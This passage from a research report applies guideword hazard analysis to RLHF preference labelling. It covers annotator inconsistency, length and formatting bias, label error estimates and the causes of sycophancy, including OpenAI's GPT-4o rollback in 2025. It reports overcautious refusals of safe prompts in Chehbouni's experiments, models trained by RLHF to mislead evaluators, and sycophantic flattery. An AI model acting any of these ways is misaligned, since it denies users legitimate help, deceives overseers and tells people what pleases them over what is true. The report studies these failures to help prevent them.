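Users of a deployed chatbot judge answers to their own questions and don't work shifts, so their feedback avoids several of these problems. Its main weakness is that users choose whether to respond. Suppose 70% of users prefer blunt answers and 30% prefer gentle ones, but those who prefer gentle answers are three times as likely to give feedback. Then 56% of the feedback (0.9 / 1.6) favors gentle answers. Filtering out careless users wouldn't correct this, because everyone who responded was sincere. A developer could give more weight to the kinds of users who rarely respond, if it knows which kinds those are.

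Kirk and colleagues observe that existing public collections of user ratings come from narrow communities and lean towards coding and similar tasks. They applied their ranking method to data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly better there than in PRISM. The difference may be due to what people discussed or why they took part, as well as who they were.

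People can also click the same rating for different reasons. In PRISM, the model that a participant rated highest in the opening turn answered the rest of the conversation. Kirk and colleagues could not rule out that some people rated a bad model highest because it would be more fun to talk to. Applying the guide word EARLY to the timing parameter leads an analyst directly to a thumbs-up given before the outcome, but the node table has no parameter for a user's reasons.

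Cai and Li's method for finding careless users, which compares a stronger model with a weaker one, has to deal with the same ambiguity. In their model, the chance that a user picks the stronger model's answer is:

P = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often the stronger model's answer is better. Suppose a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time. The user could be fully attentive (η = 1) while the stronger model is better only 60% of the time, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) while the stronger model is always better. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons to determine μ. This would help identify users who click at random, but not those who click for the wrong reason. A user who always picks the more flattering answer will look attentive if the stronger model flatters more, and inattentive if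 the two models flatter equally.

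## Hazards in labelling responses

An annotator who has enough time and clear instructions and doesn't use a chatbot can still record a choice that isn't worth learning from. Some annotators have no preference between the responses. Others prefer one for how it looks, often because the facts are hard to check. As before, the design intent is informed choice, and the grades follow the same strict rule.

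| Fault | Guideword + parameter | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator chooses without a preference | NO + grounds of the judgement | Prompted directly |
| Length, layout or a confident tone sways the choice | AS WELL AS + grounds of the judgement | Prompted directly |
| A small change of wording sways the rating | AS WELL AS + grounds of the judgement | Prompted only with knowledge |
| The position on the screen sways the choice | AS WELL AS + grounds of the judgement | Prompted only with knowledge |
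| The annotator can't check the answer and rewards what looks right | OTHER THAN + grounds of the judgement | Prompted directly |
| Both responses are bad and the label marks the less bad one | None | Not prompted |

The first five faults arise in the judgement node and the last in response sampling. The node table lists the difference in quality between responses, but none of its parameters would lead a team to ask whether either response is acceptable.

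### Choosing without a preference

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that preference data contain many such answers. They distinguish four kinds of response and look for them in PRISM, whose participants scored models' answers on a 100-point scale.

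| Kind | What the annotator does | One person's scores for the same answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no preference but answers anyway | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Misreads the task or the response | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 |
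| Genuine preference | Holds a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement with a political opinion: 63 and 85 | 1 |

They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions when people construct their preferences, and fixing the interface or screening annotators when there are artefacts. Only genuine preferences are fully suitable for training.

To find these cases, the team searched PRISM for nearly identical prompts that the same person had rated more than once, and counted ratings that differed by at least 15 points as inconsistent. This flagged 136 of 683 pairs, or about 20%. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses, and 44 of those also came from the same model. The 44 cases in the table are therefore a small, selected group. The team sorted them by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so a greeting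 was bound to be classified as a non-attitude.

A robustness check in the same paper found a much higher rate, 55% of about 44,000 pairs, at the same similarity threshold. The two figures are hard to reconcile. The larger count may include different models' answers to the same opening message, which people had good reason to score differently.

The second test used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri's team picked three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. One person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In four other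 pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, but annotators rated the milder one more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases.

### What inconsistency can show

These swings are large, but they don't show that the annotators had no preference. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7. If people had answered at random, the averages should have been about the same, so either the wording pushed many people in one direction or many of them thought the first request was worse. On a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

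A more direct test is to show someone the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses to their own ChatGPT questions, where one response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

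There are at least two ways to get 68%. If each person would choose their favourite 80% of the time, two choices match with probability:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Alternatively, people might have a settled preference in 36% of comparisons and toss a mental coin in the rest:

0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68

Both calculations ignore ties. A third round wouldn't separate these explanations, since all three choices would match 52% of the time in either case. But they call for different treatment, because an 80% lean is a real preference that the Bradley-Terry formula can represent, whereas the coin tosses should be left out. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak but real lean can be defensible, but they are concerned that standard methods can't distinguish it from no preference, or from a preference that depends on the wording.

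Consistency also depends on the task. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual comparison of human and AI evaluators, repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the options swapped and found people over 90% consistent on average. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who rated how similar two responses were gave stable answers after a long delay, even with the order reversed. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that qualified evaluators were often inconsistent when both responses were complex and good. Some of their choices were circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of scores can reproduce. Labels that reflect no real preference are therefore probably most common where the responses are close in quality, and good models produce many such pairs.

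### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues' appendix suggests that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed a smaller share of harmfulness verdicts than the 18.6% they report. They repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Filtering, which meant drawing panels only from the more consistent half of annotators, changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) compared with panels drawn from everyone. Drawing panels only from the less consistent half changed 11. The published figure seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

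The average ratings of the two halves differ by 13.2 points out of 100, with the more consistent annotators rating more harshly. The paper also says that filtering moved the average rating by this amount, but if the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

A more serious problem is how the team measured inconsistency for this analysis. They divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings, and did not use repeated prompts. They took a ratio near 1 to indicate a weak or absent preference. But Li and colleagues had built their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator should give varied ratings within a theme.

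Suppose an annotator rates three prompts about drugs 10, 50 and 90 because they are harmless, borderline and dangerous respectively, and rates three about privacy the same way. The ratings vary at least as much within each theme as overall, so the ratio is 1 or more and the annotator looks unreliable. Another annotator gives every drugs prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 20 without considering the individual requests, and gets a ratio of 0, which counts as perfectly stable. People who judge by topic score better on this measure, so a filter based on it could remove some of the more discerning annotators. The "inconsistent" group might also have been more lenient because its members recognised the milder prompts.

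Repeating identical comparisons avoids this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. A 5% repeat rate adds $250 to the $5,000 cost of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which seems too few for judging individuals. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true consistency is 68% would usually score between about 48% and 88%, a range that overlaps heavily with the scores of someone choosing at random. The repeats are more useful for estimating the consistency of a whole batch. They also can't detect an annotator who consistently applies the wrong standard, such as always picking the flattering response.

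Another safeguard is to let annotators say that they can't choose. The Bradley-Terry formula has no place for such an answer, but Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train reward models on graded labels that include "about equal or unsure". Their model learns boundaries that divide the gap between two scores into bands, one for each grade. If the middle band runs from −0.5 to 0.5 (illustrative values), the probability of the middle label is:

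P(equal or unsure) = σ(0.5 − gap) − σ(−0.5 − gap)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability is about 24% for a gap of 0.2 and 11% for a gap of 2. Grading also keeps the distinction between slight and strong preferences, which matters because people repeat the slight ones much less reliably. A preference team should probably give "equal" and "unsure" separate buttons. An annotator who knows nothing about rent law may be unsure which response is better for the tenant, but this doesn't mean the two are equally good.

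### Length, layout and tone

Researchers identified length and tone early on as two of the improper considerations suggested by the guide word AS WELL AS. Singhal and colleagues found that longer responses tended to win in preference datasets. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that an assertive tone affected how many factual errors annotators noticed.

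A preference for longer answers can be justified. In the tenant example, response A may be longer because it explains the risk of eviction, and a well-informed annotator would want that explanation. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that users sometimes explicitly ask for detail. The difference in length can also be small. In the data examined by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

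The largest recent measurement comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes. They added measures of layout and language to a Bradley-Terry model that already accounted for differences in quality between the models being compared. The figures below are for a difference of one standard deviation, and the last column gives the resulting chance of winning for a response that would otherwise win half the time.

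| Feature | Increase in the odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | 8.3% | 52.0% |

Each feature's estimated effect depends on which other features are in the statistical model. Bold text appeared to raise a response's odds of winning a vote by 27% when the researchers tested it alone, but by 19% once they included other formatting. Long answers tend to have more bold text, headings and lists, so the votes can't show precisely which feature people responded to. They also can't show that people were wrong to respond to it. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 language models by at least ten places in the ranking, but the adjusted ranking matched outside tests of ability no better than the original.

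Factors other than the text may also influence voters. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the site's data, warns that a fast response may seem more reliable than a slow one and that some voters may not read both answers carefully.

An experiment can separate form from content by changing only the form. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more jargon-heavy or vaguer while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored them. The reward models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, and people mostly agreed. With jargon and vagueness, however, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half the pairs.

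The reward models seem to have exaggerated weak patterns in their training data. In a sample of those data, when only one response contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The exaggeration may be partly because a reward model scores responses instead of voting on them. If it has learned to give lists a small bonus, it will score a response with a list above an otherwise equal one every time. A feature that annotators prefer about two-thirds of the time can then appear in nearly all of the policy's answers.

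Bharadwaj's team reduced the problem by training the reward models on extra pairs in which the padded, vague or jargon-filled version lost. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, averaged over these features and flattery. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes, however, that methods for removing a preference for length often overcorrect and harm performance. Its more modest standard is that extra words alone should never make a wrong answer beat a right one.

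### Answers that annotators cannot check

An annotator who doesn't know rent law can't tell whether withholding rent could lead to eviction, and may then choose the response that sounds more authoritative. The guideword is OTHER THAN, because the annotator judges how convincing the answer is instead of whether it is right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains on such judgements. It used reading-comprehension questions and programming problems whose answers the researchers could check. Skilled evaluators from universities and the freelance site Upwork judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. The researchers compared how often the evaluators approved of answers with how often the answers were correct. They also measured how often the evaluators accepted wrong answers, using only questions that both versions of the model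 got wrong so that a change in accuracy couldn't distort the comparison. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks.

Bharadwaj's results suggest that people aren't easily fooled by every surface feature. Jargon and vagueness generally didn't mislead participants, although they could see a plainer version of the same answer alongside. A policy in training has more ways to mislead, because it can try many kinds of wrong answer and the reward model reinforces whichever kind annotators failed to notice. A team applying OTHER THAN would readily think of an annotator who can't check the law. It might not realise that training selects for errors the annotator misses, so a safeguard that works on the first batch of responses could fail on the fifth.

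An interface that requires annotators to pick a winner can make this worse. In *PARIKSHA*, people still picked a winner in 53% of the comparisons where they had marked both responses as containing made-up material, and AI judges did so in 87%. Some of the human choices may have been sensible, since one invention can be less harmful than another.

To detect when a wrong but well-written answer has convinced an annotator, the developer needs outside information, such as a housing lawyer's opinion on a sample of answers or test results for code. Repeating the comparison wouldn't help, because the same answer would probably convince the annotator again. Agreement between annotators wouldn't help either if they all lack the same knowledge. The developer could also add test pairs in which the more polished answer is known to be wrong. Easy test pairs can reveal inverted labels, but they can't show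 whether annotators notice a well-written mistake.

### Random errors and biases

Careless clicks are equally likely to favour either response, while a preference for confident answers always shifts labels towards the more confident one. The table compares these two kinds of error when each affects 10% of the labels. The gap is the difference between the scores of responses A and B under the Bradley-Terry formula.

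| | Clear preference for A | Gap | Slight preference for A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preference | 80% | 1.39 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 10% of labels flipped at random | 74% | 1.05 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 10% of labels moved from A to B | 70% | 0.85 | 45% | −0.20 |

Careless clicks, like randomly inverted labels, shrink the gap but leave A ahead unless they flip more than half the labels. A bias of the same size turns a slight preference for A into a slight preference for B, and it would reverse the clear preference if it moved more than 30% of the labels. Collecting more labels reduces the uncertainty in all of these figures, but if the process is biased, it only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

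Developers can sometimes turn a bias into random error. Suppose one annotator in ten always clicks the left-hand response, and response B always appears there. A true preference of 55% for response A would be recorded as 49.5%, and B would win. If the software places the responses at random, the recorded share for A is 54.5%.

Position seems to have a small effect on people's choices. On Compar:IA, the first model won 49.94% of the votes. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favoured the second response by about 5 percentage points, though stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Individuals may still be biased when the overall split is even, since people who favour the left may cancel out people who favour the right. AI judges show larger effects. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response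 almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first response instead. When they saw each pair in both orders, they picked whichever response came first 15.0% of the time and whichever came second 4.2% of the time.

### How many labels are wrong

Published estimates of label error vary widely, even for the same dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a trained model confidently predicts a different one. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a separate reward model and counted how often it scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one.

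| Dataset | Who labelled it | Flagged by Pan and colleagues | Disagreement found by Djuhera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% | – |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% | 20–30% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% | 20–30% |
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | People | 39.0% | – |
| SHP | People | 47.8% | – |

The estimates for HelpSteer differ by a factor of at least five, and neither is a direct count of mistakes. When a reward model disagrees with a label, the reward model may be the one at fault. If the labels are right with probability q, the reward model is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability:

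q × m + (1 − q) × (1 − m)

Agreement of 75% between a reward model and the labels could mean that the labels are perfect and the model is right 75% of the time. It could also mean that the model is right 80% of the time and about 8% of the labels are wrong. Errors that the model and the labels share, such as a bias toward long answers, count as agreement, so they don't lower the figure.

Pan and colleagues' figures are also harder to interpret because their method scores responses one at a time. Their count for Anthropic's dataset, 321,600, is nearly twice its number of comparisons, so they apparently split each pair into a "good" chosen response and a "bad" rejected one. When both responses are good, the rejected one then looks mislabelled, even though the annotator made a reasonable choice between them. The chosen one likewise looks mislabelled when both are bad.

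### The less bad of two bad responses

*Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), reports that Anthropic's dataset contains many pairs of the second kind. For the "harmless" part of the data, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and marked the more harmful of two responses, and the other became the chosen response. The researchers read 4,200 of these chosen responses, a tenth of the total, and sorted them by hand.

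| Chosen response | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, confusion or a repeat of the question | 44.5% |
| Harmful: answers the request or expresses harmful views | 43.7% |

Only one researcher labelled each response, so another might have judged some borderline cases differently. All the annotators' labels in the sample could be correct as comparisons even if most of the chosen responses are poor examples to imitate, so the audit doesn't imply that 88% of the labels are wrong. For example, an annotator who prefers a confused answer to a racist one has followed the instructions and chosen sensibly.

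Chehbouni's team then trained three small, older models on the data. After training on only the helpful part, GPT-2 refused almost nothing. With the harmless part included, it refused 61% of unsafe requests but also 34% of safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, up from 0.1%, often in replies stating that it hadn't understood the question. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the apparent gain in safety probably came from these replies.

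The model also learned from which topics appeared in each part of the data. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part, where people were trying to provoke bad answers, while "young" and "old" were more common in the helpful part. The trained GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 30% of those that mentioned young people. When the researchers removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms, the model's refusal rate on safe prompts in a general test fell from 34% to 23%.

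A team could catch this fault by adding "quality of the better response" to the parameters for response sampling. The interface could then let annotators say, after each choice, whether the response they picked is good enough to send to the user. If an annotator says no, the developer will know to write or generate a better answer before training on the pair.

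## How biased labels produce sycophancy

Preference labels that favour the user's side can make a model sycophantic, but researchers disagree about how much of the sycophancy in today's models these labels cause.

### What counts as sycophancy

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. The model endorses a claim, a preference or the user's opinion of themselves when the situation calls for correction or resistance. By this definition, three kinds of reply that people often confuse with sycophancy are harmless:

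| Behaviour | What the chatbot does for the tenant | Sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Says "I'd be careful here" before explaining that withholding rent can lead to eviction | No, because it still corrects the tenant |
| Deference to a user who is right | Accepts the tenant's correction after misreading the date on the lease | No, because the tenant is right |
| Warmth | Says that three weeks without heating sounds miserable, then gives the same warning | No, because sympathy doesn't change the advice |
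| Sycophancy | Tells the tenant that they are completely in the right and should stop paying | Yes |

Warmth and sycophancy may be harder to separate in training than in theory. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showed in a 2026 *Nature* paper, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### A slight preference for agreement

The usual explanation is that annotators slightly favour agreement, the reward model learns to score it higher, and the policy then produces more of it. Much of the early evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which tested five AI assistants. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

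To look for a cause, the team had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred.

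The same team wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared persuasive answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the mistake. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher when it came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the users being agreed with and couldn't look anything up, so some of them were probably persuaded by a false answer rather than flattered by it. The test was also severe, because the researchers picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

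Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the preference in three datasets, using a language model to grade how much each response agreed with the user. The last column of the table leaves out the many pairs in which both responses agreed with the user equally.

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Preferred response agreed less | Win rate of the more agreeable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
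| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference is sensible, since users are often right. Cases where the user makes an invalid claim about morals or relationships are more revealing. In these cases, Chatbot Arena annotators preferred the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, so Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured pushback.

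Even sensible labels could produce sycophancy. If most users in a dataset are right, responses that agree with the user will usually win, and a reward model may learn to reward agreement whether or not the user is right. Bhattacharjee's team raised this possibility but didn't train a model on the labels to test it.

### How optimisation amplifies it

Suppose two responses are equally good except that one endorses the user's mistaken belief, and annotators choose that one 55% of the time. Its score is then ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20 higher. At the optimum, this gap multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.20/β), or about 7.4 when β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.1. The result also depends on how often the starting model agreed:

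| Starting rate of agreement | Final rate, β = 1 | Final rate, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 88% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% |

When the penalty weight β is 1 and the starting model is evenly split, the policy agrees exactly as often as annotators preferred agreement. A weaker penalty amplifies their slight preference, so the policy agrees more often than that. The calculation assumes an exact reward model, a policy that reaches the optimum and responses of equal quality. If annotators gave the honest answer an advantage of 0.20 for its accuracy, that would cancel out their preference for agreement, and the policy wouldn't agree more often than the starting model.

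Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general condition. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be its score. For a given prompt, the change in the rate of agreement is:

change = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z

The covariance measures whether A and e^(r/β) tend to be high together across the responses that the starting model would write, and Z is the average of e^(r/β) across the same responses. Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when the starting model's agreeing responses have a higher average e^(r/β) than its correcting ones. In the example with a 50% starting rate, the covariance is 1.61 and Z is 4.22, which gives the increase of 38 points from 50% to 88%. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity, so in their paper a larger β means stronger optimisation.)

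When optimisation is very weak, the condition reduces to asking which group has the higher average score. The answer can change as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses flatter the user mildly and beat an honest answer 60% of the time, while the tenth is so blatant that it wins only 1% of the time. The average gap in score is then:

0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09

Very weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement. But at β = 0.1, the optimal policy would strongly favour the mild responses and almost never produce the blatant one, so agreement would rise from 50% to about 98%. A developer who checks only that annotators reject blatant flattery could miss this increase.

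Shapira's team also tested the theory on real reward models. For each factual question in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that bias in a reward model leads to sycophantic answers. It is weaker evidence that the bias comes from annotators, because a reward model can favour agreement for other reasons.

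Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since people may favour those that match their own beliefs. If so, feedback from a chatbot's users should be especially prone to this bias.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

An experiment with hypothetical scenarios in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggests why users might reward sycophancy. People considered a conflict with someone else and read a chatbot's response to it. Sycophantic responses raised their rating of the response's quality by 0.63 points and their likelihood of using the chatbot again by 0.82. A thumbs-up would record these two effects, but not that the same responses made people 2.08 points surer that they were in the right and 1.34 points less willing to repair the relationship.

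OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

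Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the old version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in its release process measured it. It chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

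The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

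### Running the study backwards

Suppose a guideword team had met when OpenAI proposed the new signal. The node is feedback from deployed users, and its record might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Design intent | Add reactions that show how well answers served the people who asked |
| Guideword and parameter | MORE + weight against paid labels |
| Deviation | Users' clicks count for too much |
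| Cause | The developer adds a reward signal from clicks, which dilutes the main signal |
| Consequence | The policy moves towards whatever earns a thumbs-up, including agreement with users who are wrong |
| Safeguards | (1) The main reward signal; (2) fixed test questions; (3) an A/B test; (4) expert testers |
| Recommendation | Measure sycophancy at several weights before release |

The team finds a problem with each safeguard on the list. The deviation itself weakens the main reward signal. The test questions didn't measure sycophancy, and the A/B test relied on users' approval, which was the source of the bias. Only the expert testers offered an independent check, and the company could overrule them.

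A safeguard against sycophancy can fail when users' clicks get more weight. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while clicks score the flattering one 0.5 points higher. If clicks have 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.02 points. These values are illustrative, since OpenAI's accounts don't give the weights.

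Any team applying MORE would have asked whether clicks might count for too much. To write down the consequence, the team had to know that users tend to approve of answers that agree with them and that the main signal was limiting sycophancy. Sharma's team had published evidence of the first 18 months earlier, and OpenAI's engineers were in the best position to know the second. The grade is therefore "prompted only with knowledge". It may still be generous, because anyone choosing parameters for this node after April 2025 is likely to include the weight of user feedback. EARLY + timing leads more directly to the problem in OpenAI's first explanation, since a user who clicks at once can't yet know how the advice turned out.

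A warning in a hazard record might not have changed the decision. OpenAI released the model despite a warning from its testers, and a guideword team usually has no authority over the design. A recommendation to test for sycophancy might have made more difference, because the test would have given the company a bad result to weigh against its good ones. If the team had met before training, there would have been time to build the test. Someone would still have had to treat a bad result as a reason to delay. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

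### Sycophancy from other sources

Preference labels can't explain all sycophancy. Sharma's team found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) make a broader case against explaining sycophancy by preference labels. They tested three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. A base model has learned only to predict text. It then goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate example answers, and then preference training. The table averages the three models' scores.

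| Test | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters users who ask for personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues note that the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training.

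These results are weaker evidence about human annotators than the paper's title suggests. Language models wrote many of the SFT examples, and those models had been through preference training themselves, so the bias could have entered that way, as Yang's team acknowledges. The preference pairs for at least OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came largely from AI judges or from a rule that ranks a large model's answer above a small one's, so results from those models can't show how much harm human labels do.

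The disagreement is partly about what to measure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable stranger's. But when the user objected without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept their answer, while every later version gave it up more often than its base did. This tendency was present after SFT, and in Tülu 3, preference training then reduced it.

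*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 versions of 30 open models and found that most already yielded to pressure before SFT. Unlike Yao, Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer to a moral question themselves, then measured how often the model abandoned it. In one OLMo 3 model, yielding rose sharply when the developer added instruction-style examples late in the base model's training, so a "base" model may already have been trained on many conversations. Later training raised the average rate of yielding in some cases and lowered it in others, and largely determined which questions the final model would yield on.

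Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the labels rarely reward it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 factual questions and objected to its correct answers. The model abandoned those answers 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards. The training data contained no examples of a model giving in to such objections. In pairs where one response endorsed a user's false premise and the other did not, the labels favoured the endorsing response only 10.6% of the time.

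The sycophancy came from the choice of models that wrote the responses. For half the pairs, a large model wrote every chosen response and a small one every rejected response, and in tests the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. OLMo 3 apparently learned the difference between the two models, including a tendency to give in that was not visible in any individual pair. When the researchers swapped the labels on these pairs and trained on them alone, the trained model's rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

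A guideword team could approach this fault by applying AS WELL AS to "difference in quality" and asking what else separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. The team would need to know that a model can pick up a trait from answers that don't display it, so the grade is again "prompted only with knowledge". Reading the pairs wouldn't help. Blank's team tried filtering out the 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely linked to the behaviour and found almost no improvement.

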